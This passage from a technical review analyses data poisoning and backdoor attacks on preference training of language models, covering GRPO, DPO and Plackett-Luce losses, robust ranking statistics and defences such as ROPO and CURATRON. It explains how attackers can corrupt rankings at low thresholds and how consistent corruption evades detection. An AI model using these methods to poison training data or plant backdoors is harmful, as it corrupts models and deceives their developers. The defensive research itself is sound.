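In the mixed groups, dividing by the standard deviation multiplies the malicious advantage by 2.0 to 2.3, a nearly constant factor that a change in the learning rate could offset. Subtracting the mean limits the attack, because malicious responses gain less as honest ones improve and gain nothing when every response is right.

The malicious responses also change the advantages of the honest ones. If three of the nine honest responses are right, adding the malicious responses lowers the advantage of each right response from +1.41 to +1 and of each wrong one from −0.71 to −1. The honest responses' advantages all keep the correct sign, so most of the harm comes from reinforcing the malicious text.

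The division matters more when the malicious share is small. Blagoev and colleagues calculated the total push towards malicious text when every honest response fails. If malicious responses make up a share $p$ of the group, the push is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ with the division and $p(1-p)$ without it. Both are largest when $p$ is one half. When $p$ is one fifth, the push is 80% of its maximum with the division and 64% without it. None of the training runs removed the division to test these calculations.

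Mixing honest responses into the same group as malicious ones may offer some protection. When each participant contributed part of every group, the phrase attack failed at low levels of malicious participation. When participants supplied whole groups, the arithmetic attack was almost as effective at low levels as at higher ones. An attacker who writes a whole group controls what the malicious responses compete against. But Blagoev and colleagues varied the share of malicious participants for a different attack in each arrangement, so the arrangement may not explain the whole difference.

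### From poisoned pairs to poisoned rankings

DPO compares only two responses at a time, so its low poisoning threshold is not evidence that listwise losses are fragile. The reward model in Rando and Tramèr's PPO pipeline also trained on pairs. Comparing the two thresholds can therefore show the effects of the number of training stages, the length of training and the attacker's knowledge, but not the effect of the number of responses in each comparison. If anything, the results show that a small share of coordinated errors can be dangerous without any coupling in the loss.

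A limited search of arXiv for papers from 2025 onwards found no attack study that corrupts full rankings and compares pairwise with listwise losses at an equal budget, where every loss is given the same poisoned rankings. Wu and colleagues describe their 2026 paper as the first on robust listwise preference optimization for language models when the ranking labels are uncertain. Their top-rank corruption resembles an attack, but it follows a fixed rule and has no trigger.

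Without a trigger, correct rankings compete with poisoned ones, and in the gradient calculations Plackett-Luce needed a larger corrupted share than the all-pairs loss before a promoted bad response rose in the fitted order. A trigger removes that competition if every ranking with the trigger puts the worst response first. Both losses are then lowest when the model learns the poisoned order, so such a test might find that neither loss protects a model that trains for long enough.

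Plackett-Luce and the summed all-pairs loss could still differ in how quickly the model learns the attack. If the model starts out confidently applying its normal preferences to prompts with the trigger, ranking the worst of four responses first pushes that response up only about a third as hard under Plackett-Luce as under the all-pairs loss. Plackett-Luce might therefore slow an attack that promotes a harmful answer, but not one that moves the best answer to last place.

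## What protection do robust ranking statistics offer?

Robust statistics is the study of estimates that stay accurate when some of the data are wrong. Its two main measures of protection are influence, which is how far one data point can move an estimate, and the breakdown point, which is the smallest share of corrupted data that can move it by a stated amount. By these measures, some ways of combining rankings can withstand dishonest answers from almost half of the annotators. But they need many judgments of the same responses, and a preference dataset often has only one ranking per prompt.

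### How hard an absurd label pulls

Suppose five judges give an answer scores of 6, 7, 7, 7 and 8, so the mean and the median are both 7. If someone types 70 in place of one of the 7s, the mean rises to 19.6 and the median stays at 7. A larger typing error would raise the mean further, without limit, so a single score has unbounded influence on the mean but only bounded influence on the median.

Another option is to drop any score more than 5 points from the median and average the rest. A small error moves this estimate a little, but the 70 has no effect. Statisticians call this kind of influence redescending because an error's effect grows with its size and then falls back to zero.

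The logistic loss behind DPO has bounded influence, but it isn't redescending. The size of its gradient with respect to each score never exceeds 1, but it grows as the model assigns the label a lower probability of being right, from 0.5 at a probability of 50% to 0.999 at 0.1%.

At each stage of Plackett-Luce, the gradient on a misplaced response's score is bounded, but it doesn't shrink as the ranking becomes less plausible. Summed over the stages, the bound is higher when the ranking puts the best response last than when it puts the worst first.

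These limits apply to the pull on the scores, not to the change in the network's parameters. How much the fitted scores finally change also depends on the comparison graph.

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, measure influence as the rate at which the fitted parameters change when a small share of flipped pairs enters the data. They prove that this influence stays bounded but doesn't return to zero for DPO and three DPO variants designed for noisy labels. For IPO, which uses a squared loss, the influence is unbounded.

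Yet IPO lost the least quality on prompts with the trigger in Fu and colleagues' backdoor tests. The theory covers a few flipped labels and an extreme score gap, not an attack that corrupts the label of every example containing the trigger. Influence is therefore a poor guide to which loss will hold up best under a coordinated attack.

Redescending influence, which Fujisawa and colleagues build into a new training loss, also has limits. It would ignore a correct label if the model were confidently wrong. It also does little about near-ties, because a flipped label between two almost equal responses has a probability of about one half and doesn't stand out as an error. The theory assumes that the correct model gives flipped labels very low probabilities, which fits gross errors much better than near-ties.

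### Average ranks and median rankings

The statistics of rankings usually calls annotators voters and responses items. One of its oldest methods, the Borda count, orders the items by their average rank over all N voters. If one voter moves an item from last place to first, its rank in that vote changes from K to 1, so its average rank improves by

$$\frac{K-1}{N}.$$

If one of $N$ voters moves an item from last place to first, every other item drops one place in that vote, which worsens its average rank by $1/N$. With 100 voters and nine items, the moved item's average improves by 0.08 of a place and each of the others worsens by 0.01. If the item had trailed a rival by one place on average, 12 such votes would put it ahead. Each voter can change an item's average more when the list is longer, because the item can move further.

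A median ranking limits how much one voter can change the result. The usual version, the Kemeny median, is the ranking that disagrees with the voters on the fewest pairs in total. Each voter has one vote on each pair, whether they put D one place above C or eight. If the majority opinions on all pairs fit into a single order, that order is the median.

Suppose all honest voters rank the items in the same order. The table shows the share of dishonest voters needed to reverse two neighbouring items.

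| Method | K = 4 | K = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Borda average | 25% | 11% |
| Kemeny median | 50% | 50% |

Suppose that in a Borda count over four items, honest voters rank them A, B, C, D and attackers rank them D, A, B, C. Each honest voter puts C one place above D, and each attacker puts D three places above C, so one attacker cancels three honest voters. With K items, one attacker cancels K−1 honest voters, so the threshold for reversing the last two items is an attacker share of $1/K$.

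The all-pairs loss has the same 25% threshold because it orders responses by average wins, which gives the Borda order. The Plackett-Luce threshold was higher for this attack but only 22% for burying the best response. An attacker who can choose the error therefore needs no more corrupted rankings against Plackett-Luce than against the average, and about half as many as against the median.

Finding a Kemeny median is very slow for long lists, but four responses have only 24 possible orders and nine have 362,880, so a computer can check them all. Getting enough voters to rank the same responses is harder, and with only one voter the median is that voter's ranking, however wrong it is.

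### Why near-ties are fragile

The median's 50% threshold assumes that the honest voters agree. If 51 of 100 voters rank the items A, B, C, D and the other 49 rank them in reverse, switching two votes from the first ranking to the second reverses all six pairs in the median.

Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis*, measured this fragility with a breakdown function, which gives the smallest share of whole rankings that an attacker must change to reverse a given share of pairs. In one example with four items, changing less than 5% of the rankings reversed more than half of the pairs in the Kemeny median. They compared medians based on different distances between rankings, including Borda, and none was the most robust at every level of damage.

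Huang and colleagues use a related measure in their leaderboard study. They call a leaderboard robust at a given level if removing that share of votes cannot change its top k models, whichever votes are removed. Because they use an approximation to find damaging votes, they can prove that a leaderboard is fragile but not that it is robust.

Goibert and colleagues make the median harder to break by allowing ties. Their method starts from a median ranking and merges neighbouring items into one group, or bucket, when voters are close to evenly split between them. Suppose 51 of 100 voters prefer C to D. Under a strict ranking, two changed votes put D ahead. If the method treats any split up to 55–45 as a tie, it takes seven changed votes to put D strictly ahead.

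In tests on four items, merging greatly improved robustness when the data contained near-ties, and it only slightly increased average disagreement with voters. The results were similar for random Plackett-Luce distributions. Merging made no difference when almost all voters agreed or when their rankings were almost random.

Part of the improvement comes from how damage is measured. The main breakdown function doesn't count an attacker splitting a tie, in either direction, as damage. Merging every item into one bucket would therefore give perfect robustness but no information, so the threshold for a tie has to reflect how much a developer cares about small differences.

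In preference training, treating two responses as tied would mean leaving the pair out of the loss or giving it little weight, as GraphDPO and LiPO-λ do in different ways. This reduces the harm from honest mistakes in ranking nearly tied responses. It doesn't protect against an attacker who ranks a bad response first, because the attacker's ranking can make that response look like a clear winner.

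### When some voters are malicious

*Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine, 2022) limits the attacker by the number of malicious voters, who can corrupt every comparison they make and coordinate with each other. The attacker knows the true scores, the honest votes and the ranking algorithm.

Rank Centrality, a popular way to estimate Bradley-Terry scores, fails when a fixed share of voters always prefer the worse item. Its error then doesn't shrink to zero as the data grow. The method runs a random walk that tends to move from each item to the items that beat it, and scores each item by the time the walk spends there. In a simulation with 200 items, the final ranking was almost unrelated to the true one when about 30% of voters always preferred the worse item.

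One robust method has the same voters compare an item with each of its opponents. It then identifies voters whose combined answers lie far from the median voter's and removes groups of suspicious voters before running Rank Centrality. With enough votes, it tolerates any share of malicious voters below one half.

No method can do better for all possible scores. If half of the voters follow one set of scores and half follow another, the data look the same whichever half is honest.

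For an item with eight opponents and 20% malicious voters, the theorem requires at least 400 voters per pair. The thresholds from the proof would also remove nobody unless there were more than $10^{21}$ items, so Datar and colleagues used stricter thresholds in their simulations. With those thresholds, the method roughly halved the error under the most damaging attack they tested, but the theorem's guarantee no longer applies.

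Liu and Moitra (2021), in *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics*, also measure corruption as a share of voters, but each voter submits a full ranking. They assume that honest rankings follow a Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less likely by a constant factor for each pair of items it reverses from a central order. Their method handles up to 10% malicious voters, and its error doesn't grow with the number of items. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it needs roughly (number of items / corrupted share)² rankings. For four items and 5% corruption, that is (4/0.05)², or 6,400 rankings.

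Liu and Moitra motivate their robust method by noting that one outlying ranking can usually seriously damage a maximum likelihood estimate. For a Mallows model, however, the maximum likelihood order is the Kemeny median, which a single vote can change only when the result is already close. They acknowledge that simple majority votes are enough when honest voters are fairly consistent. Their method matters more when honest voters' rankings are so noisy that many pairs are nearly tied. In 2021 they left the question of efficient robust methods for other ranking models open.

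Le Caillec, van Elst and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip*, study networks without a central server. Each computer in the network holds one ranking, and neighbours repeatedly average their data until they agree on a result. The budget counts corrupted computers, each of which is one voter. For Borda and similar rules, they prove that the final order can't change while the corrupted share is below

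$$\frac{r}{2\,\lVert\phi\rVert}.$$

Here $r$ is the distance from the average of the voters' vectors to the nearest point where the order changes, and $\lVert\phi\rVert$ is the length of the longest vector that one ranking can produce. For Borda, a ranking's vector is its list of ranks. If all honest voters agree on the order of four items, the vector (1, 2, 3, 4) has length 5.48 and the nearest tie is 0.71 away, so the bound is 6.5%. For nine items, the bound is 2.1%. The true thresholds are 25% and 11%, so the bound is safe but very conservative.

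They also simulated 3,000 voters ranking seven items, with the corrupted voters submitting the correct order in reverse. Both Borda and Copeland, which counts each item's majority wins minus its losses, withstood much more corruption than the bound allows. Copeland began to fail at a lower level of corruption than Borda, but had smaller errors at higher levels.

Some attacks on Borda are stronger than the reversed ranking, which Le Caillec and colleagues call the worst case. If all honest voters rank the items A, B, C, D, a reversed ranking puts D only one place above C, so 50% of the voters must be corrupted to swap the two. Submitting D, A, B, C puts D three places above C and lowers that share to 25%. The simulation may therefore make Borda look safer than it is. It also required the corrupted computers to follow the averaging procedure after submitting their rankings, which a real attacker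 might not do.

### Corrupted pairs that leave no trace

In *Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions*, Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) limit the number of compared pairs an attacker can corrupt. Each edge of their comparison graph records how often one item beat another. An attacker who knows everything can add edges, delete them or replace their results, and the remaining edges are uncorrupted.

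When each honest edge shows the exact win probability, the true Bradley-Terry scores can be recovered only if, for every division of the items into two groups (a cut), more honest edges than corrupted ones cross between the groups.

One of their examples has five items and seven compared pairs. The true scores, as shares of the total, are 10%, 20%, 20%, 20% and 30%. The attacker changes only the results for the three pairs that link the first two items to the other three, to fit new scores of 20%, 40%, 11%, 11% and 17%. The second item now ranks first, and the fifth, which was the best, ranks third. The results for all seven pairs fit the false scores perfectly, so the data contain no sign of an attack.

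Under this condition, protection depends heavily on the layout of the graph. In a chain where each item is compared only with its neighbours, one corrupted edge is enough, because a single edge joins the two sides of each link. If annotators compare every pair, the easiest target is a single item with its K−1 edges. The attacker must corrupt at least half of these, which means two edges with four items and four edges with nine. Two real datasets that the researchers considered had cuts with so few edges that corrupting one was enough.

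For large random graphs, the condition limits corruption to 25% of each item's edges. If an attacker splits the items into halves, about half of each item's edges cross the split, and the attacker needs to corrupt half of those.

Recovering the scores efficiently is harder. Agarwal and colleagues propose a method that checks cycles of compared items for contradictions. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, then A should beat C at 4 to 1. If the data show C beating A at 4 to 1, at least one of the three edges is corrupted, and other cycles through the same edges help identify which. Even in the densest graphs, the proof covers corruption of at most 0.8% of each item's edges, although the method tolerated much more in simulations with 50 items.

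The different budgets are hard to compare. Suppose 40 annotators all rank the same nine responses and one of them is dishonest. That is 2.5% of both the voters and the rankings. But the dishonest annotator has voted on all 36 pairs, so every edge contains some corrupted data and none is fully honest in Agarwal and colleagues' sense. Datar and colleagues similarly argue that, in practice, honest and malicious votes are likely to be mixed on the same edge.

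### An attempt to repair preference data

*CURATRON* (Nguyen, Naresh and Tulabandhula, 2024) applies robust ranking to language model training. For each prompt, it builds a table of the probabilities that each response beats each other response and converts them to log-odds. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of response $i$ beating response $j$ are the difference in their scores, $s_i - s_j$, so the table has rank 2 and two of its columns determine all the others. A few corrupted entries break this pattern. The method splits the table into a rank-2 part, which it keeps, and a sparse part, which it treats as corruption.

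Even under the most favourable conditions, the guarantee tolerates fewer than $n/1024$ corrupted pairs per response, where $n$ is the number of responses to the prompt. A prompt therefore needs more than 1,024 responses before the guarantee covers one corrupted pair per response. The guarantee also requires millions of comparisons per pair, even with only 15 responses, so any evidence of practical value has to come from the experiments.

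In a synthetic test with 500 items, the method's error stayed low as corruption increased, while Borda, Rank Centrality and maximum likelihood did worse. The corruption was unusually easy to spot because it was random and shifted the log-odds by 5 to 10, enough to turn an even match into odds of at least 148 to 1.

In another test, which used 15 responses to one prompt, the method restored the table exactly when random errors affected 10% of the comparisons. When the researchers added 15 artificial bad responses and assumed the results of their comparisons, the method restored the table exactly even with 40% of the comparisons corrupted.

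In the most realistic test, the researchers used DPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on responses to 80 prompts. GPT-4 had rated up to 34 responses per prompt, and the researchers converted its ratings into win probabilities. They then added five dismissive responses to each prompt, such as a refusal to spend time on the question, and altered the win probabilities so that these responses ranked at the top. They used AlpacaEval 2 to measure how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's, adjusting for answer length.

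| Training data | Win rate | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.20% | 1,725 |
| Corrupted | 0.00% | 170 |
| Repaired | 10.84% | 1,718 |

The attack ruined the model, and repairing the data removed the damage. The repaired data gave a better result than the original data, which suggests that something besides the repair affected the scores. Each condition had one training run, on randomly sampled training pairs.

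In the tests on real responses, Nguyen and colleagues calculated the probabilities from a single score per response, so the tables followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly before corruption. Real annotators would produce noisier tables that don't have rank 2 even when everyone is honest. The researchers used ratings as a substitute because they found no public dataset in which several judges compare responses to the same prompt.

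The attack was also easy to detect because each dismissive response did well against only some of the others, in a pattern that no set of scores could produce. An attacker who gave a dismissive response a high score and filled in every comparison to match would produce a table of rank 2, the same kind of consistent corruption that left no trace in the five-item example. The tests therefore show that the method can repair scattered errors in a detailed table, but not that it can stop an attacker who knows how it works.

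### When repeated judgments reveal an error

The pairs in a single ranking are always consistent with each other. The six pairs in the corrupted ranking D, A, B, C are as consistent as the six in A, B, C, D. Splitting the ranking into pairs creates more training examples but no independent evidence, because all six pairs come from one judgment.

An annotator who judges the six pairs separately may contradict themselves. Suppose the true order is A, B, C, D and the annotator makes one mistake.

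| Distance between the two misjudged responses | Three-way cycles created | What a checker can learn |
|---|---|---|
| One place | 0 | Nothing |
| Two places | 1 | One of three judgments is wrong |
| Three places | 2 | Which judgment is wrong |

If the annotator prefers C to B, the result is the consistent order A, C, B, D. If they prefer C to A, there is a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but reversing any of these three judgments would remove it. If they prefer D to A, two cycles appear, and only reversing that judgment removes both. Separate comparisons therefore reveal serious mistakes more easily than mistakes about near-ties. *Pref-GRPO* already compares every pair in a group, so a developer could check its judgments for cycles. A dishonest annotator could still avoid creating a cycle by answering all six questions as though D were the best.

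Detecting that kind of error requires another annotator. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If every pair had a right answer and the contractors made mistakes independently, each would be wrong about 16% of the time. A majority of three would be wrong about 7% of the time, and a majority of five about 3%. But with the same total number of rankings, using three annotators per prompt would reduce the number of prompts from 33,000 to 11,000.

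Overlapping lists are a compromise that requires less annotation. If two annotators each rank four responses, their rankings can be compared on one pair when the lists share two responses and on three pairs when they share three. The comparison won't reveal a misplaced response that appears in only one list.

When annotators find a misplaced response, they can often remove it and keep the rest of the ranking. Under Plackett-Luce, the relative odds of choosing one response over another don't depend on which other responses are available, a property that *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) connects to the model's internal consistency. Deleting D from the ranking D, A, B, C therefore leaves a valid ranking of A, B and C.

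The same approach can protect the scores used in groupwise training. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) studies panels of language model judges that each rate the same response on several qualities, and it counts the corruption budget in judges. It replaces the mean with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' ratings. The geometric median can withstand failures by just under half of the panel. It was about 19% more accurate than the mean when corruption scrambled the ratings across qualities. Its advantage was much larger in another test that involved scores far outside the rating scale, but a simple range check would have caught many of those scores. The mean worked better with ordinary random noise.

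Extra judges help less if they fail on the same responses. Acharya and colleagues measured correlations of about 0.5 between judges' failures. If two judges each fail 10% of the time, both would fail in 1% of cases if their failures were independent, but in 5.5% at that correlation. A majority of a three-judge panel would then fail in at least 5.5% of cases, compared with 2.8% if failures were independent.

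Most prompts in a preference dataset are ranked by only one annotator. If that annotator is dishonest, they control all of the prompt's votes, and no method can recover the true order from those votes alone. Other prompts may still help, because a reward model trained on thousands of them can assign a low probability to a false label, and several training defences rely on this. A backdoor trigger weakens that evidence too, because the attacker controls every judgment of the prompts that contain it, which exceeds the one-half limit on corruption that applies to any method.

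## Which defenses suit listwise and groupwise training?

Most preference datasets have only one ranking per prompt, which rules out the voting methods of robust statistics. Developers can instead change the loss, how they turn rewards into advantages, or how they collect labels. Some of these defenses can treat a suspicious label differently from a plausible one, while others weaken the effect of every label or rely on errors cancelling out over many examples.

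### A Plackett-Luce loss that assumes the worst

Wu and colleagues suppose that an adversary can move a share $\rho$ of a label's probability from the recorded ranking to any other ranking of the same responses. Training then minimises the highest average loss that the adversary could cause:

$$L_{\text{robust}} = (1-\rho)\,L(\text{recorded ranking}) + \rho\,\max_{\text{rankings}} L.$$

The worst ranking lists the responses from lowest score to highest, so the program can find it with one sort instead of checking every ranking. The sort takes almost no compute.

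Suppose the model gives A, B, C and D scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and $\rho$ is 0.05.

| Recorded ranking | Ordinary loss | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 1.16 | 1.46 |
| D, A, B, C | 4.16 | 4.31 |
| D, C, B, A | 7.16 | 7.16 |

The robust loss raises the loss most for the correct ranking. It leaves the loss and gradient unchanged for the completely reversed ranking, which is already the worst one. It therefore doesn't give less weight to a label that looks wrong.

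The formula's second term depends only on the model's scores, so it is the same whichever ranking the annotator recorded. Subtracting the correct label's gradient from the corrupted label's cancels this term and leaves an excess gradient $1-\rho$ times its ordinary size. At $\rho = 0.05$, the defense removes 5% of the excess gradient.

The second term mainly limits the model's confidence. It is lowest when all the scores are equal, so it pulls them together. With two responses and a correct label, the loss is lowest when the model gives the better response a 95% chance of winning, whereas ordinary DPO's loss keeps falling as that probability approaches 100%.

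The table shows the robust loss's Kendall's τ on the Qwen3 models, with the change from ordinary Plackett-Luce in brackets.

| Training rankings | 0.6B, ρ = 0.05 | 0.6B, ρ = 0.10 | 8B, ρ = 0.05 | 8B, ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.276 (−0.012) | 0.284 (−0.004) | 0.347 (−0.015) | 0.340 (−0.022) |
| Near-tie, 40% | 0.274 (+0.006) | 0.264 (−0.004) | 0.356 (+0.008) | 0.333 (−0.015) |
| Near-tie, 100% | 0.262 (+0.018) | 0.246 (+0.002) | 0.327 (+0.005) | 0.319 (−0.003) |
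| Top-rank, 40% | 0.251 (+0.008) | 0.236 (−0.007) | 0.329 (+0.008) | 0.293 (−0.028) |
| Top-rank, 100% | 0.154 (+0.035) | 0.116 (−0.003) | 0.146 (+0.043) | 0.076 (−0.027) |

$\rho = 0.10$ did worse than $\rho = 0.05$ in nine of the ten combinations of model and training rankings, and worse than no correction in nine. With $\rho = 0.05$, the loss beat ordinary Plackett-Luce in every corrupted condition, including all six on the older Qwen2.5 models, but did slightly worse on clean data for all four models. Most of the gains are smaller than the 0.023 gap between two supposedly identical runs in the same paper, so their consistent direction is better evidence than any single score.

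Wu and colleagues also tried larger values of $\rho$. At $\rho = 1$, the loss no longer depends on the recorded ranking, and τ fell to about zero (between −0.03 and −0.05) in all three sweeps. A developer therefore has to tune $\rho$ within a narrow range, ideally on clean rankings. Ordinary Plackett-Luce with earlier stopping would be a useful comparison, since the correction works mainly by limiting confidence.

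When a reward model ranked freshly generated responses, the correction helped lists of four more than pairs. For the 8B model, the best setting raised how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model from 25.0% to 27.7% with two responses, and from 23.8% to 28.9% with four. The 0.6B model gained 2.4 points with two responses and 4.6 with four. The percentages are consistent with a test set of about 256 prompts. At that size, each 8B figure has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so the larger gain for lists could be due to chance.

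Other robust objectives can make errors worse. Two pairwise methods in the same experiments are designed to handle shifts in the data by giving more weight to pairs with high loss, but mislabeled pairs often have high loss too. Under full top-rank corruption, these methods scored −0.056 and −0.016 on the 8B model, compared with 0.039 for plain DPO.

### Losses that correct or doubt a label

Another family of pairwise losses adjusts each label's pull on the scores. The simplest is cDPO, which assumes every label is wrong with the same probability $\varepsilon$ and subtracts $\varepsilon$ from each label's pull.

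*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) introduced rDPO, which corrects for random flips on average. If the model gives the recorded label a probability $p$ of being right, DPO pulls with strength $1-p$ and rDPO pulls with strength

$$1 - p + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

The extra pull applies to correct and flipped labels alike. Over many labels, the extra pull from the correct ones exactly offsets the damage from the flipped ones, so the expected update matches that of DPO on clean labels. But the excess gradient from a single flipped label grows by a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is 1.25 at a 10% flip rate and 5 at 40%.

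In *Provably Robust DPO*, rDPO kept its performance on a sentiment task with 40% of labels flipped, while plain DPO got worse. rDPO's correction assumes random flips at a known rate, so it did little against the backdoors described earlier.

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, instead reduce the pull of labels that contradict the model. Up to a constant, their loss for one pair is

$$-\log p + \alpha(1-p).$$

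The first term is ordinary DPO. The second can tolerate random flips because flipping a label changes $1-p$ to $p$. With a flip rate $\eta$ below one half, its average is $(1-2\eta)(1-p) + \eta$, which is minimized at the same $p$ as without flips. Alone, this term would push the model to complete certainty even on a 51–49 majority, so ROPO keeps some of the DPO loss. The experiments mostly used $\alpha = 14$.

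Every so often, ROPO also discards the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. It then samples new responses to the prompts from those pairs and treats these responses as worse than the original ones.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) introduces FA-DPO, which estimates a separate flip probability for each pair from the responses' lengths, their likelihoods under the model, and their implicit rewards. Training alternates between the flip predictor and the language model. If a pair's estimated flip probability is above one half, FA-DPO trains on the opposite label.

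The table compares the pull of one label under these losses, with every assumed flip rate and $\rho$ set to 0.1 and the common factor $\beta$ left out. A negative pull lowers the model's confidence in the label.

| Model's probability that the label is right | DPO | Robust Plackett-Luce, two responses | cDPO | rDPO | ROPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | −0.09 | −0.09 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
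| 60% | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 0.28 | 0.07 |

Only ROPO and FA-DPO give less weight to a label when the model assigns it a very low probability than when the model assigns it a plausible one. This resembles the redescending influence of Fujisawa and colleagues' loss, although the weight in ROPO never falls to zero. ROPO and FA-DPO both depend on the model having already learned enough to recognise an error, and both also give less weight to a correct label if the model assigns it a low probability. ROPO gives the most weight to near-ties, so it gives little protection against honest mistakes between similar answers.

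Liang and colleagues flipped labels at random and had GPT-4 compare the trained models with a fixed set of answers. These are the win rates for Mistral-7B:

| Method | UltraFeedback, no added flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flipped | TL;DR summaries, no added flips | TL;DR summaries, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6% | 82.7% | 63.0% | 49.6% |
| rDPO | 87.0% | 83.2% | 62.4% | 52.6% |
| ROPO | 91.1% | 87.7% | 79.0% | 75.8% |

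ROPO's performance fell the least as noise increased. It also led by 16 points on summaries when no flips were added. The researchers think errors already in the dataset may partly explain that lead, but ROPO also trained on newly sampled responses, which could have contributed.

In an ablation on UltraFeedback with 40% of labels flipped, changing the loss raised DPO's win rate from 82.7% to 86.3%, discarding pairs then raised it to 88.1%, and adding new responses lowered it slightly. Liang and colleagues call the filtering the most effective part, but the new loss contributed about twice as much in this ablation.

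FA-DPO did much better than the other methods in its own tests. With 40% of UltraFeedback labels flipped, Llama-3.1-8B picked the better response 78.9% of the time after FA-DPO, compared with 66.6% after ROPO, 65.0% after DPO and 64.0% after rDPO. FA-DPO's advantage in generated answers was similar for this model but smaller for Pythia-1B, where FA-DPO scored 69.8% and ROPO scored 67.3%.

However, the test favoured FA-DPO because Xu and colleagues flipped labels according to a logistic model of pair features, and FA-DPO also fits a logistic model. They restricted FA-DPO to length features, but the simulated flip probabilities closely followed length. Real annotators may make mistakes for reasons that these features don't capture.

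### Discarding a list or only part of it

ROPO and FA-DPO work on pairs, so a developer with rankings could split each ranking into all its pairs and apply either method to them. Filtering out whole lists would be simpler, but it would also discard the correct comparisons in them.

| Error in the ranking | Wrong pairs | Right pairs lost by discarding the list | Right pairs lost by deleting one misplaced response |
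|---|---|---|---|
| Worst of four promoted to first | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Two neighbours swapped, list of four | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Worst of nine promoted to first | 8 | 28 | 0 |
| Two neighbours swapped, list of nine | 1 | 35 | 7 |

Deleting only the wrong pairs would lose no correct comparisons, but the filter has to catch every wrong pair. In the earlier example, the model scores A, B, C and D at 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the recorded ranking is D, A, B, C. The model gives the three wrong pairs probabilities of 5% (D over A), 12% (D over B) and 27% (D over C). A filter that removes pairs below 20% would remove the first two and keep the third. D's only remaining comparison would then be a false win over C, and training would push D above C.

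The three errors come from one misplaced response, so a better filter would add up the evidence against each response. All three of D's pairs contradict the model, while A, B and C each have only one such pair. Deleting D removes every error and leaves a usable ranking of A, B and C, but the model learns nothing about D. For a neighbour swap, removing only the doubtful pair discards less data.

This favours partial deletion over discarding the list, if the model is accurate enough to locate the error. If a ranking looks random throughout, or its annotator is found to be dishonest, the correct pairs are harder to trust and discarding the whole list makes more sense. This comparison is only a calculation. Liang and colleagues trained on pairs, as did Xu and colleagues, so their results don't show which kind of deletion works better for rankings.

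### Soft targets and a reference model

Wang uses soft targets, which give the probability that a response is better, for both pairs and lists.

With a hard label, a flip changes the gradient on each score by 1. With a soft target $q$, a flip changes it by $|2q-1|$. Reversing a 55–45 judgment therefore changes the gradient 10% as much as a hard-label flip, while reversing a 95–5 judgment changes it 90% as much. Soft targets mainly protect against mistakes about near-ties, and they require accurate uncertainty estimates from the annotator or reward model.

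In the listwise version, a softmax turns rewards into target probabilities, so each response's target again depends on the other responses' rewards. If four responses have equal rewards, each gets a target of 25%. Overrating one of them by 2 points raises its target to 71% and lowers the others to 10% each. Converting rewards to ranks first would limit the effect of an extreme score, since an inflated reward could move a response no higher than first place.

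Wang compared raw rewards with transformed ones, and a transformed version did best at all three noise levels when the noise occasionally produced extreme values. The evidence for soft targets was weaker. In one version of the study, hard labels beat soft ones in eight of twelve pairwise settings, including two of the three with flipped labels. A flipped soft target still favors the wrong response, and a target calculated from a noisy reward can assign a high probability to the wrong response.

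Anchoring the loss to a reference model, as standard DPO does, can limit the effect of a wrong soft target. Suppose the reference model prefers the better response at odds of 4 to 1, and a wrong soft target gives that response only a 30% chance. With $\beta = 1$, Wang's default, the loss is lowest at odds of $4 \times 0.3/0.7 = 1.7$, so the model still prefers the better response. At $\beta = 0.1$, the label's log-odds count ten times as much, and the model learns to prefer the worse response. With a hard label, the loss has no finite minimum, so the reference doesn't stop the model from continuing to move towards the error.

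An anchor's protection depends on a good reference model, soft targets and a fairly large $\beta$. Refreshing the anchor during training improved performance by 5% to 11% over a fixed anchor in three of the four noisy scenarios in which Wang compared the two. Refreshing also removes some protection against a consistent error, because each refresh makes the current model the new anchor.

### Changing the baseline or scale in a group

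For GRPO, the easiest change is to remove the division by the standard deviation. In earlier experiments, this often helped with noisy reward models but not with wrong answer keys. If rewards have no fixed range, it also allows one response to get an enormous advantage, which dividing by the standard deviation prevents.

A leave-one-out baseline compares each response with the mean of the others. This sounds more robust than it is. In a group of $G$ responses,

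$$r_i - \bar{r}_{\text{others}} = \frac{G}{G-1}\,(r_i - \bar{r}),$$

so the result is the ordinary mean-centred reward multiplied by a constant. A wrong reward still enters the baseline of every other response. Leaving a response out of its own baseline has a different purpose: it keeps the baseline independent of the response whose log-probability it adjusts, which avoids a bias in the policy gradient.

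Leaving a response out of the standard deviation as well can make an outlier's effect worse. The following table uses the earlier example of eight responses that deserve rewards of 1 to 8, where the reward model gives the worst response a reward of 101.

| Rule | Overrated response | Best clean response | Worst clean response | Gap between the clean two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +2.64 | −0.28 | −0.47 | 0.19 |
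| No division by the standard deviation | +84 | −9 | −15 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out mean and standard deviation | +48 | −0.30 | −0.51 | 0.21 |
| Median as centre, ordinary division | +2.82 | +0.07 | −0.10 | 0.18 |
| Median as centre, bounded distances | +1.67 | +1.07 | −1.27 | 2.34 |

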